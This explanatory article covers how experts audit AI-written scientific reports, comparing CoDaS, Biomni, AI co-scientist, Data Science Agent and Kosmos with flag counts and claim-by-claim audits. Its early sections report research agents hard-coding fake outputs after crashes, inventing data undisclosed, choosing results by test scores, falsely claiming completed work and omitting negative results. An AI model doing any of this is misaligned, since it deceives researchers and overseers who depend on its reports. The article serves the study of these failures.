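# How experts audit AI-generated scientific reports for hallucinations, statistical errors and biological contradictions

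## What is an AI-generated scientific report, and what does it mean to flag one?

An AI-generated scientific report is a research write-up, with methods, results, interpretation and references, that an AI system produces mostly by itself after a person gives it a question and usually a dataset. The systems that write these reports are often called "AI scientists". Each consists of one or more agents, which are large language models (programs trained to produce text) connected to tools that let them search databases and run code. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that several AI scientists have produced findings that laboratory work confirmed. Other reports contain invented data or references to papers that don't exist. One way to learn how far to trust these reports is an expert audit, in which people who know the subject mark the faults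 they find and explain why each is a fault.

Experts have audited reports from five systems in particular. CoDaS, built mainly at Google, is a set of cooperating agents that searches smartwatch and phone data for candidate biomarkers, meaning measurable signs (such as resting heart rate) that go along with a disease. Its developers, Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, compared its reports with those of three other systems. Biomni is a general biomedical agent that writes and runs Python code and can search the medical literature. Google's Data Science Agent is a fixed program that loads and cleans a dataset, computes correlations and trains predictive models, and it uses a language model only for the write-up. Google's AI co-scientist generates research hypotheses and ranks them through debates between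 agents, with data analysis as a side module. The fifth system, Edison Scientific's Kosmos, was not part of that comparison. It runs data analyses and literature searches in parallel for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*).

These systems differ greatly in how long they run. On one dataset of 7,497 people, CoDaS ran for 8.3 hours and AI co-scientist for 7, while Biomni finished in under 12 minutes and Data Science Agent in under three. This account of the three rivals comes from CoDaS's developers, who had a stake in the comparison.

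### From a question and a dataset to a report

Generating a report starts with a data file and a request such as "find signals from wearables that go with depression". The system then searches the literature, analyzes the data, chooses which findings to report, interprets them and writes the text, roughly in that order. The larger systems repeat the early steps several times, and the simplest skip some steps.

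The best evidence on where faults enter AI-generated reports comes from Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks and kept every file from the 800 runs. A separate AI agent compared each final report with the code, logs and data behind it and labelled the failures. Human experts labelled 50 of the runs as a check, and the two sets of labels agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The tasks came from seven scientific fields, so the percentages below show where failures arise but are not error rates for biomedical reports.

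In the literature search, an agent queries a database, retrieves abstracts or whole papers and summarises them. This step can introduce made-up references, or real references that do not support the sentences citing them. The second error appeared in 19% of the runs.

The next step is the analysis code. In CoDaS, ordinary pre-written programs calculate the statistics, while language models propose what to calculate and comment on the results. Biomni's model writes the code itself. In 72% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the code did something different from the method in the report. Invented data can also enter at this step. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents try to reproduce physics papers, describes a recurring sequence. The agent writes plausible simulation code, the code crashes or runs too slowly, and the agent then fills the output files with hard-coded values or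 a hand-fitted curve, leaving files that have the right format and look complete.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found something similar in two open-source systems. They occasionally made up a dataset, or used only part of the one supplied, without disclosing this in the paper they produced. In some tests, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so no legitimate method could score above 80% or 70% respectively. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, one system still reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%.

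An analysis usually produces far more results than a report can hold, so only some can be included. On its depression dataset, CoDaS began with 145 statistical measures and kept 34. This selection may favour results that look good by chance. Luo and colleagues found that both of the systems they studied chose which experiments to report partly by looking at scores on the test data, and a score chosen that way is almost certain to overstate performance.

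Interpretation means explaining the numbers. For example, the system proposes that irregular sleep goes with depression because an unstable body clock impairs emotional regulation. At this step, a report can contradict established biology, or it can present a by-product of the data processing as a discovery, as happened in 52% of the runs.

The system writes the report last, and at this stage it can attach a real number to the wrong experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) calls this misattribution and distinguishes it from fabrication, where no run produced the number. As a safeguard, CoDaS uses a program to list every reportable number in a Fact Sheet before its agents write any prose. The agents are instructed to copy numbers from that list, and another program compares the draft with it. A list of numbers does little to prevent omissions, though, and 78% of the runs Fei and colleagues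 examined ended in a report that overclaimed and left out negative results.

The agents in that study also had to review their own drafts. In 82.5% of the runs, they found a critical problem but submitted the conclusion unrevised. Checking worked better in a project described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Subordinate agents invented or misstated results five times, but the lead agent had explicit instructions to double-check their work, and none of the five errors reached the final draft.

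None of this shows in the prose, because a language model can write an equally smooth methods section whether the code ran, crashed or never existed. Any contradiction is between the report and the files the system left on disk, and most readers get only the report. Luo and colleagues tested how much those files help by asking a language model to judge whether a piece of AI-generated research contained a methodological fault. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. (*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives later figures for this work of 53.7% and 81.5%.) A human expert given only the paper may well do better than the model, but still lacks the same files.

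Newer models have reduced only some of these errors. Fei and colleagues found that the strongest systems invented evidence much less often, but all eight systems made claims the run did not support about equally often. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, the number of times an agent falsely claimed to have completed work ranged from 1 to 12. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) suggests, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that a fluent, authoritative tone may itself win readers' trust.

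### Three sorts of statement

If readers can't judge a report by its prose, someone has to check its statements, and the way to check a statement depends on where it came from. Mitchener and colleagues sorted the statements in Kosmos reports by whether they came from data analysis, the literature or interpretation, and gave their expert evaluators separate instructions for each type. The examples here come from reports on the brain chemistry of mice, some of which had cooled into a torpor-like state while others stayed warm.

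For a data-analysis statement, the expert repeats the analysis with their own code, without seeing the system's code. The numbers don't have to match exactly as long as the central idea holds. One report included a very strong negative correlation, in the warm mice, between the proportion of a certain type of membrane fat and carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. The expert who reran the analysis found a weak, non-significant correlation. The system had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice.

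To check a literature statement, the expert searches for papers and cites them. For example, Kosmos wrote that carnosine has specialised roles at the cell membrane, where it removes one class of harmful by-products. The evaluator objected that carnosine dissolves in water, so it probably acts mostly outside the membrane, and that the literature mainly supports its action on a different class of by-products.

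Experts check interpretations differently, without doing any analysis. They were told to take the reported results as correct and decide whether the conclusion follows from them. In the cooled mice, the membrane fat made up 31.0% of its group, compared with 30.0% in the warm mice, and the report described this as an adaptation that could protect the membrane. But the figure for untreated mice was in between, at 30.6%. The evaluator didn't dispute the numbers, but doubted that such a small shift meant anything and refuted the statement. Two experts could reasonably disagree about a case like that, though they should soon agree on whether the values of some mice were swapped.

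### The statistics a reader needs

Most data-analysis statements in biomarker reports rest on a handful of statistical ideas, and CoDaS's own results supply an example of each.

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no consistent trend) to +1. Among the 7,497 people in the depression dataset, the correlation between variability in sleep duration and score on a depression questionnaire was 0.252, so irregular sleepers had a weak tendency to score higher. The square of this correlation is about 0.06, which means that people's rank on sleep variability accounts for about 6% of the variation in their rank on depression.

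The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated. For the sleep result it was below 0.001. With thousands of participants, a small p-value often accompanies a trivial effect. In the same dataset, variation in hourly phone unlocking had a correlation with depression of just 0.059 and still a p-value below 0.01, and CoDaS discarded this correlation.

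A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values around an estimate. The method used to calculate it should capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. For the sleep correlation, the interval ran from 0.23 to 0.27. An estimate should lie inside its own interval, so a reader can identify one that falls outside as an error without checking the data.

Testing on held-out data means setting some participants aside, searching for patterns in the rest, and then checking for those patterns in the group set aside. In a dataset of university students, CoDaS found a correlation of −0.145 between a measure of evening incoming calls and a depression score, but in the held-out students the correlation was +0.435. A correlation that changes direction between two parts of the same study is no basis for a biomarker, and the developers marked this one as unstable.

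AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model separates people with a condition from people without it. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. CoDaS scored 0.535 on the student data, barely above chance. Data Science Agent scored 0.429 on a task about insulin resistance, which is below chance.

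Label leakage occurs when a predictor contains the outcome it is supposed to predict. Doctors calculate the usual index of insulin resistance from fasting glucose and fasting insulin, so a model that uses glucose to "predict" the index is partly predicting the index from itself. The developers of CoDaS saw this when they switched off some of its safeguards. Features such as the square of blood glucose entered the model, which then appeared to explain 96% of the variation in insulin resistance, against 39% for the full system. Although glucose squared had passed 10 of the 11 statistical checks, knowledge of how the index is calculated revealed the leak.

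### What a flag is

An expert flags a report by marking that it contains a specific kind of fault. Kim and colleagues' reviewers could flag hallucinated content (material presented as fact with no support), statistical errors, logical flaws and biological contradictions, and they had to justify each flag in a free-text field on the form.

The same form also asked for judgements that are distinct from flags. Reviewers gave each report seven quality scores from 1 to 5, for things like soundness and clarity. A score of 2 for soundness conveys an overall impression but does not identify what is wrong or where. Reviewers also chose an editorial verdict, from accept to reject, which covers the whole report and may have nothing to do with error. One reviewer described AI co-scientist's output as "just suggestions of ideas", which is a fair reason to reject a paper even if every sentence in it is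 true.

Fact-checking also differs from flagging because the checker judges every statement on a list, including the correct ones, as Mitchener and colleagues' evaluators did with 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. A reviewer who flags marks only the problems they notice in the report. The unflagged parts may be correct, or the reviewer may have skimmed them or lacked the data to test them, so an absence of flags is weak evidence that a report is right.

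Flags can also be mistaken, which is why they need a written justification. Another reviewer wrote of AI co-scientist that "some of the figures look hallucinated". That may be true, but nobody can check it without knowing which figures the reviewer meant and what looked wrong. The complaint that a Biomni report contained "an AUC-ROC of 0.517, statistically indistinguishable from random noise" can be tested, and the answer depends on how many people the model was scored on. With 1,000 people, half of them with the condition, chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.018 either way, so a useless model might well produce 0.517. With 7,500 people, the typical variation shrinks to about 0.007, and a useless model would land that far from 0.5 only about once in a hundred tries. The reviewer would then be wrong about the noise, though still right that the model is too weak to tell patients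 apart.

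## What did experts flag when they reviewed biomarker reports from four AI systems?

The complaints about Biomni's AUC and AI co-scientist's figures come from a user study in which Kim and colleagues compared CoDaS with three other AI systems. Fifteen experts reviewed the four systems' reports as if for a journal and recorded 54 flags, including 3 for CoDaS and 26 for Biomni. But reviewers accepted a CoDaS report without revision in only 2 of 21 assessments (each one expert's review of one report).

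### The reports and their readers

All four systems worked on the same three datasets. The largest, used in the depression example, covers 7,497 American adults who wore a Fitbit and let researchers log their phone use for about four weeks. Another follows 497 undergraduates at the University of Washington, some of them in more than one year, and over half of its values are missing. The third combines smartwatch data from 1,078 adults with fasting blood tests, and the systems had to find signs of insulin resistance in it.

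CoDaS ran on preview versions of two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro for research and coding and Gemini 3 Flash for quick, repetitive jobs. Kim and colleagues don't name the models behind the other three systems, so some of the gap between the systems may come from the models rather than from how the developers used them. Kim (2026) presented the same study on Google's research blog on 21 August 2026, in *An AI tool for prioritizing candidate biomarkers from wearable sensor data*, and renamed CoDaS the Biomarker Discovery Framework. Kim repeated the verdicts but left out the flag counts.

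The experts came from eight academic and industrial institutions and worked in medicine, biomedical data science, machine learning, bioinformatics or digital health. They had between 0 and 19 years of research experience, with an average of 6.7. Kim and colleagues write that all the panelists had done peer-reviewed biomedical research or reviewed manuscripts, which is hard to reconcile with anyone having zero years of experience. The labels on the quoted comments go up to R16, although there were 15 experts, perhaps because someone dropped out.

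The experts worked in 34 sessions, so many of them must have taken part more than once. In 21 sessions, a reviewer read reports from CoDaS, Biomni and Data Science Agent on one dataset, which makes 63 assessments. Nine of these sessions covered the large depression dataset, eight the insulin-resistance data and four the student data. In the other 13 sessions, a reviewer scored AI co-scientist on the same form, which brings the total to 76 assessments. On the blog, Kim says CoDaS was scored in these 13 sessions, but that must be a mistake, because the paper gives 21 verdicts for CoDaS and 13 for AI co-scientist.

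Kim and colleagues do not state how many different reports the experts read. There were only 12 if each system wrote one report per dataset, and two details suggest that this was the case. When Kim and colleagues calculated how well reviewers agreed, they counted the "common items" that each pair of reviewers had scored. There were typically four, which is how many a pair would share if both had read one report from each system on the same dataset. Several reviewers also complained about the same AUC of 0.517 in a Biomni report, probably because they had read the same report.

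If so, the 76 assessments are repeated readings of about a dozen documents. Nine people would have read the same CoDaS report on depression, and one bad Biomni run could have drawn flags from eight or nine reviewers. The flags would then be good evidence about those reports but much weaker evidence about what each system usually writes, because another run on the same data could have gone better or worse.

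### The reviewer's task

Reviewers first entered their background, peer-review experience and assigned dataset. They then received a page of instructions to apply the standards of a high-impact journal and check rigorously for hallucinations and other safety problems. Ordinary referees are not warned about invented content, so these reviewers were probably more alert to it than most readers would be.

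Reviewers read one report at a time, with the PDF and the form side by side on the screen. Labels such as "Model A" replaced the systems' names, and the developers reshuffled the labels for every session. The developers also gave all the reports the same layout and figure style. Reviewers did not know what result the developers expected, how many systems were in the comparison or what other reviewers had written.

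This blinding was incomplete. On a later screen, reviewers were asked to rank four anonymous systems, which revealed how many there were. The contents of a report could also identify its source. CoDaS runs 11 statistical checks on its findings and describes them in its reports, and one reviewer praised a report for its "11-step battery". A reviewer who had read one of these reports could have recognised another in a later session, whatever its label.

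The seven quality scores came first on the form:

- novelty, or how original the proposed biomarkers were;
- soundness of the methods;
- presentation;
- plausibility of the findings as biology;
- statistical validity;
- reproducibility, meaning whether the report gave enough detail for someone to repeat the work;
- limitations, meaning how well the report acknowledged its weaknesses.

The experts then gave an editorial verdict (accept, minor revision, major revision or reject) and a percentage. Kim and colleagues define the percentage as the share of the manuscript that an expert would keep in a revision, but their caption for that part of the form calls it the percentage of human effort saved. These are different quantities, since a researcher might keep most of a draft and still save little effort if every number in it needs checking.

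Reviewers flagged problems last and had to give a written reason for each flag. The published counts cover hallucinations, statistical errors, logical flaws and biological contradictions, plus a category for anything else. Kim and colleagues don't mention giving reviewers the code, logs or data, so the flags cover what an expert can notice by reading the report.

After reading the reports, reviewers ranked the systems and estimated how long the same research would take by hand. Their estimates averaged 37 working days and ranged from 5 to 90.

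### The flags

| System | Assessments | Hallucination | Statistical error | Logical flaw | Biological contradiction | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDaS | 21 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Data Science Agent | 21 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| AI co-scientist | 13 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Biomni | 21 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 26 |

The totals for AI co-scientist come from fewer assessments, so they look smaller than they would have over 21.

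The types of flags roughly fit how the systems work. Data Science Agent, whose results come from a fixed program, received one flag for hallucination and 14 for statistics, logic and biology. One of the 14 was for ranking sodium and chloride among the top markers of insulin resistance. The numbers behind such a ranking can be real, but the system has no step that checks whether the ranking makes sense. By contrast, AI co-scientist mostly generates ideas, and more than half of its flags were for hallucination. Biomni's model writes both its own analysis code and the text, and reviewers flagged it in every category. However, the counts are so small that two or three flags from one strict reader would change these patterns.

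CoDaS received three flags. The statistical flag was for a confidence interval that did not contain its own estimate. CoDaS checks only whether the estimate and the midpoint of the interval have the same sign, so an estimate of 0.25 with an interval from 0.30 to 0.40 would pass. The hallucination flag was for incorrect citations in the reference list, which CoDaS missed despite having two components for verifying papers and references. Kim and colleagues don't explain whether the cited papers were invented or were real papers with wrong details. The third flag, under "other", was for a typesetting fault that cut something off and has no bearing on the science.

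The developers investigated these flags and concluded that the first two were isolated reporting errors, not caused by invented data or faulty analysis. They may well be right, but they don't describe a similar inspection of the 51 flags against the other systems, some of which might also have been minor or mistaken.

It is also unclear what one flag represents. Reviewers may have ticked a box for each category of fault in a report, or entered every fault separately. Kim and colleagues write that reviewers flagged "instances", which suggests separate faults, but the counts are low enough to fit either method. Biomni's seven hallucination flags could be ticks from seven different assessments, each covering any number of invented results, or seven separate faults, possibly all entered by one reviewer. The reviewers' written reasons would show which method they used, but the paper quotes only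 some of them.

### Few flags, and few acceptances

| System | Accept | Minor revision | Major revision | Reject | Average share of text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDaS | 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 56.9% |
| Data Science Agent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 24.5% |
| AI co-scientist | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 30.4% |
| Biomni | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 18.8% |

CoDaS did far better than the others on every measure here. Kim and colleagues report an 86% "non-rejection rate" for it, but that figure includes verdicts of major revision. Reviewers called for major revision or rejection in 11 of its 21 assessments. Both acceptances were for the insulin-resistance data, and all three rejections were among the 13 assessments of the two depression datasets.

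CoDaS received three flags across 21 assessments, so at least 18 assessments had none. Only two ended in acceptance, so in at least 16 cases a reviewer flagged nothing but still wanted changes or rejected the report. Reviewers also rejected reports from two other systems without flagging a fault. This happened at least four times for Data Science Agent, which had 20 rejections and 16 flags, and at least twice for AI co-scientist.

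Some of the written comments help explain why. One reviewer found CoDaS's writing "still not satisfying" and its machine-learning methods old-fashioned, complaints that don't fit any category of error. Another was "very suspicious of it and still would never accept it". A third compared the output to the work of a first-year PhD student with whom they could imagine developing the research further. Estimates of how much text to keep also varied widely, from 5% to 95%.

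Reviewers also wanted evidence that a report alone could not provide. Before considering such findings publishable, 85% would require validation on an independent group of people, 62% replication of the main findings and 47% a review of the code. Fifteen percent chose "never publishable without human involvement".

A finding can also be valid but of little use. In a separate exercise, Kim and colleagues asked 12 physicians to rate CoDaS's candidate biomarkers rather than the reports. On a five-point scale, the biomarkers averaged 3.69 for validity, but 2.37 for what they would add to existing biomarkers and 2.34 for the physicians' confidence in acting on them.

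### How fair was the comparison?

CoDaS's developers chose the datasets, ran the rival systems, designed the form and reported the results. They had an interest in CoDaS coming first, but perhaps less interest in making AI co-scientist look bad, since Juraj Gottweis, who is first author on the AI co-scientist paper, also co-wrote the CoDaS paper. They describe CoDaS's checks as "most mature" on the insulin-resistance data, where it got its best verdicts. That suggests they had refined CoDaS on some of the data they later used for the comparison, an advantage the other systems didn't have.

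The other three systems were also not designed for this job. In the developers' own table of capabilities, only CoDaS has a tick for analysing time series or handling data from wearables. Google Cloud presents its data-science agent design as a tool for business and data teams in industries such as retail and finance, although the version in the study may differ. Biomni is a general biomedical system. According to Epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026), it reached expert-level accuracy on benchmark tasks and matched senior scientists at diagnosing rare diseases. Its 21 rejections in 21 assessments are compatible with that record, because writing a publishable paper from raw smartwatch data is very different from carrying out a defined task.

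The mismatch is greatest for AI co-scientist, which Google Research describes as a collaborator for generating hypotheses but which had to submit a finished manuscript in this study. One reviewer called the result "heavy on new hypothesis, but very weak on analysis", a criticism that fits a tool built to generate hypotheses. The mismatch can explain the thin analysis and many of the rejections. It is a weak explanation for the five hallucination flags, because a system that only proposes ideas has no need to present invented results. AI co-scientist was also reviewed in separate sessions, which complicates comparison with the other three systems. Reviewers of those three saw a strong report from CoDaS next to two weak ones, and the contrast may have made them kinder to CoDaS and harsher on the other two.

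CoDaS may also have drawn fewer flags because its reports leave out some results that reviewers would object to. Kim and colleagues programmed it to drop the table of predictive results whenever the best model's AUC is below 0.55. On the student data its main model scored 0.535, so the report would have omitted the table unless another model did better. Biomni and Data Science Agent printed their near-chance and below-chance AUCs, and reviewers criticised both for it. Leaving out a useless model is defensible, particularly if the text admits that prediction failed, but it also gives reviewers less to flag.

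Finally, the study included no reports by human researchers. Referees find wrong citations and faulty intervals in human manuscripts too, so without human reports for comparison, nobody can tell whether 3 flags in 21 assessments is better or worse than a competent research team would have done.

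## What changes when experts judge every claim and not only the faults they notice?

The experts who reviewed reports from CoDaS and its three rivals raised 54 flags across the four systems, but did not record which statements they had checked and found correct. In a claim-by-claim audit, experts give a verdict on every statement in a set chosen beforehand from a report. When Mitchener and colleagues audited Kosmos this way, experts supported 79.4% of the statements overall, but only 57.9% of those in which Kosmos interpreted its findings.

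### How the Kosmos audit worked

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports. They call the reports representative but don't explain how they chose them. The experts received a report, its dataset and a random sample of its statements. They marked each statement "supported", "refuted" or "unsure" and explained why. They also had to back verdicts on data analyses with a notebook of their own Python code, and verdicts on the literature with specific papers.

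The experts worked without Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. Seeing the code might have led them to repeat its mistakes, but without it they could only guess at the cause when they found a wrong number. For instance, the evaluator was guessing that values for the warm mice had been mixed up. The audit also didn't test Kosmos's citations. A sentence passed if the expert found any paper that supported it, even if the paper Kosmos cited was irrelevant.

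The written explanations let others check the verdicts. One evaluator supported a statement that certain peptides (short protein fragments) weaken a signal inside cells, and wrote that experiments in both breast cancer and heart tissue had shown this. The two references are the same paper, listed twice, so the verdict has less evidence behind it than the explanation suggests, though the statement may well be true.

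It is also unclear how independent the experts were. Mitchener and colleagues call them independent scientists, but according to the paper's list of contributions, ten of its authors evaluated Kosmos's output, including one who works for Edison. Those ten may have done only the paper's other evaluations, such as estimating how much time Kosmos saves.

### The results

| Origin of statement | Statements | Supported | Refuted | Share supported |
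|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 8 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 5 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 8 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 21 | 79.4% |

Mitchener and colleagues published the percentages and the total of 102. The other counts are reconstructed, but they are the only whole numbers that fit all three percentages and add up to that total. Interpretations made up 19% of the sample and 38% of the refuted statements, although a share based on 19 statements is only a rough estimate.

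The overall score depends on the mix of statements, and would have been about 75% with equal numbers of each type. When Mitchener and colleagues launched Kosmos, their company announced that 79.4% of the system's "conclusions" were accurate. More than half of the statements were results of data analysis, such as the size of a correlation. Few readers would call those conclusions, a word that fits interpretations better.

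Even the 57.9% may be too high, because the experts had to assume that the results behind an interpretation were correct. An interpretation that followed logically from a wrong number would pass. If each interpretation rested on one analysis and errors in the two were unrelated, only about half of the interpretations (0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.49) would be both well reasoned and based on a reproducible result.

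The Kosmos audit also lacks a human comparison, so nobody knows what share of the statements in an ordinary research paper would pass it. In the launch announcement, the developers say that PaperQA2, their literature-search agent from 2024, wrote Wikipedia-style articles with "superhuman accuracy", which implies a comparison with human-written ones.

### What happened to the "unsure" answers

The published results contain no "unsure" verdicts. Mitchener and colleagues reviewed each "unsure" answer to see whether the expert had been unable to do the analysis or the statement was unclear or incomplete. If the problem was the statement, they clarified it or supplied more information, and the expert then had to choose between "supported" and "refuted". They don't explain what they did when the expert couldn't do the analysis, or report how many answers were initially "unsure".

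Clarifying a statement before judging it again could raise the score, but people who read the report see only the unclear version. If ten of the 81 supported statements had needed clarification, for example, experts would have supported only 71 of the 102 as Kosmos wrote them, or 69.6%. The actual number that needed clarification could be higher or lower, or even zero.

Forcing a choice also blurs the meaning of "refuted". The evaluator who rejected Kosmos's claim about membrane fat in cooled mice ended with "We just don't have enough information", which is close to the form's own definition of "unsure". For literature statements, the form defined "refuted" as "not supported by the literature". An untested claim could therefore get the same mark as one that experiments had disproved.

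Other researchers have kept more categories. *When AI Does Science* (2025), a re-analysis of three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology, recommends classifying hypotheses as supported, refuted or inconclusive. In *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), human annotators used a five-point scale. A claim scored 3 if the evidence supported its general direction but not all of its scope, 2 if it clearly overinterpreted the evidence, and 1 if it was contradicted by the evidence or had never been tested. The claim about membrane fat would probably have scored 2.

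Scores also depend on how an audit treats statements with several parts. The refuted statement about carnosine also said that it binds metals. The evaluator agreed with that part, but the whole statement counted as refuted. If it had been split into three claims, about the membrane, the metals and the by-products, it would have added one success and two failures. Kosmos's evaluators could be lenient in other cases, because their instructions allowed them to mark a literature statement as supported when some parts were ambiguous. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter rule to AI-written literature reports and counted a whole sentence as inconclusive if any part of it was, so the same report would score lower under that rule.

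### Why interpretation did worst

Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos probably did badly at interpretation because it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. This is an informed guess, since they don't break down the refuted interpretations by cause. They also report that evaluators found its claims too strong.

The claim about membrane fat fits both explanations. The difference between cooled and warm mice was statistically significant but small, and the evaluator added that other changes in the membrane could cancel it out.

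In another example from the same mouse experiment, levels of several nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) had risen in the cooled brains. Cells can make nucleotides from scratch or recycle them from used parts. Kosmos found no strong correlation between the nucleotides and the raw materials for making new ones, so it concluded that the brain was recycling nucleotides rather than making them. But the data showed the amount of each substance at a single moment, not the speed of either process. The developers accept that such data can't settle the question, even if Kosmos calculated every correlation correctly.

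The developers' example of a supported interpretation comes from an experiment whose design had already largely separated the effect of temperature from that of brain cell activation. Two groups of mice had the same brain cells activated, but only one group was free to cool down. Levels of carnosine and another molecule, betaine, rose and fell together only in the cooled group. Kosmos attributed this to temperature and not to the activation, and the evaluator agreed because both groups had received the activation.

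Part of the gap may also come from how experts have to judge each kind of claim. They can check a correlation by recalculating it, but to judge an interpretation they have to decide how much speculation is reasonable. A more tolerant panel might have supported more than 11 of the 19.

### What the extra information costs

When experts judge every claim in a sample, readers can calculate what share they refuted. In the Kosmos audit, it was 21 of 102 statements, or about a fifth. CoDaS reviewers raised three flags in 21 assessments, but nobody counted the statements they examined, so readers can't calculate a similar share. The Kosmos audit also recorded which statements were right. Someone who wants to build on a supported statement can look up the expert's reasons, which don't exist for an unflagged sentence in a CoDaS report.

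A claim rated "supported" can still mislead. Kosmos reported that accounting for a third molecule reduced the correlation between betaine and carnosine from 0.910 to 0.744 and made it non-significant. The evaluator reproduced these numbers exactly. But the p-value of 0.149 fits a group of just six mice, too few for a correlation of 0.744 to be significant in this kind of analysis. A reader could wrongly conclude that the third molecule explained the link, when the correlation was still strong and the sample was tiny. The developers also acknowledge that the audit did not measure whether Kosmos had chosen worthwhile analyses, and that Kosmos tends to invent measures that are statistically sound but hard to interpret.

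Judging every claim takes far more work than flagging only the faults experts notice. Mitchener and colleagues assume elsewhere in their paper that a scientist needs two hours for one data analysis notebook. At that rate, repeating 55 analyses would take 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Huang and colleagues note that a hard claim can take hours to verify and that a report may contain hundreds of claims.

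Auditors therefore have to sample, and how they choose the claims determines what the result means. A random sample gives an estimate of how often statements in the report are wrong. Huang and colleagues instead had experts judge 40 claims per report, chosen because they were important or likely to be wrong. That should uncover more serious errors per hour, but it would probably overstate the error rate for the whole report. Experts can also misjudge the claims they check. Huang and colleagues mixed in test claims with known answers, and specialists working without assistance judged only 60.8% of them correctly. Most of the test claims were false, and the specialists worked in fields such as control theory, education and public health.

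Experts can save time by comparing a report with the system's saved files instead of redoing the science. *An atlas of transcription factor cooperation*, a 2026 study of proteins that switch genes on and off, did this for every statistic in 100 AI-written reports. An AI auditor, which did not know which of two systems had written a report, listed the claims that no saved computation supported. People then checked the listed claims and counted only the faults they could confirm. This screening saves a lot of labour, but the count leaves out any fault the AI auditor missed.

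This kind of audit also differs from the Kosmos audit in checking whether a number matches the saved output rather than whether it is accurate. If Kosmos's code swapped the values of some mice, the resulting correlation would be wrong but would still pass because it matched the saved output. An invented number close to the true value would fail, although it would have passed the Kosmos audit.

In *BGC-XPLORER*, Baev, Apostolova and colleagues (2026) report a much higher score for a narrower task. Their program searches a bacterium's genome for groups of neighbouring genes that together make compounds such as antibiotics, and a language model summarises the evidence for each group. The developers checked 77 of the model's sentences against that evidence and judged 74 correct, three imprecise and none wrong. But the software deletes any sentence whose numbers or names don't match the evidence,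 and it doesn't allow interpretation in the summary, so the model had little opportunity to make the kind of statement on which Kosmos did worst. Baev and colleagues also point out that a summary can be faithful to evidence that is itself mistaken.

### Faults that no single statement contains

Judging every statement in a report doesn't show what the report left out, and a report can omit important data even if all its statements are correct. In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) asked the AI system Kosmos to use public data to find out why some patients with inflammatory diseases don't respond to treatment. After about eight hours, Kosmos produced a polished report that claimed several major discoveries, but it had missed two highly relevant datasets. This was a serious loss because many datasets in the field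 cover only tens of patients.

Kosmos also treated two nearly identical datasets from the same research group as independent when it tested its models. Testing a model on near-copies of its training data makes it look better than it is. An expert who repeated the test would get the same inflated score and might mark it as supported, because the problem is only visible when the datasets are compared with each other. This is easy to overlook. Gulluoglu and colleagues list the same two datasets as separate cohorts in their own analysis, where they tested each model on a cohort left out of its training. Unless they removed the overlap, some of their results have the same weakness.

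An early mistake can also spread through a whole argument. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that analysed large genetic experiments with a computational biologist. Other AI agents later audited the work and found that the system had identified paralogs (genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene) by matching the first letters of their names. Some of the resulting families made no biological sense. An expert who took the families as given could reproduce every number calculated from them without noticing the mistake.

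Reviewers who flag faults freely can object to any of this, but only if they notice that something is missing. Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, made that easier by giving two raters a human-written answer to compare with each AI answer. The raters counted contradictions, factual errors and fabrications, and separately scored how well the two answers matched. Most evaluations took between 10 minutes and an hour. The AI models were old, mostly from 2023, but comparing the answers revealed faults that an error count would have missed. An answer about behaviour disorders in children had no recorded errors, yet it got the lowest possible score for matching the human answer. One rater complained that it avoided disparities and filled the space with generic text. The method works only for questions that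 people have already answered, and scientists mostly want AI systems to answer open ones.

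## How are faults sorted into kinds, and where do the kinds overlap?

Reviewers who flag faults as they notice them and experts who judge every claim both need to sort what they find into categories, because different faults call for different repairs. A system that invents results needs a program that checks its text against its files, while one that misuses statistics needs better analysis code. But many faults fit more than one category, so the count in each depends partly on where people chose to put them.

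### The categories in the CoDaS study

For each of the four named categories that Kim and colleagues used, an expert has to answer a different question by comparing the report with something different.

| Category | Question | What the expert compares the report with |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Does this content have any basis? | The data, the work done and the sources |
| Statistical error | Is the analysis valid, and are its numbers reported correctly? | Accepted statistical practice |
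| Logical flaw | Does the conclusion follow? | The report's own results and arguments |
| Biological contradiction | Does the claim fit established knowledge? | Textbooks and published research |

The categories overlap because one sentence can fail several of these comparisons at once. None of the questions is about what a report leaves out, so a reviewer who noticed that a report had omitted its negative results would have to call that a logical flaw or file it under "other".

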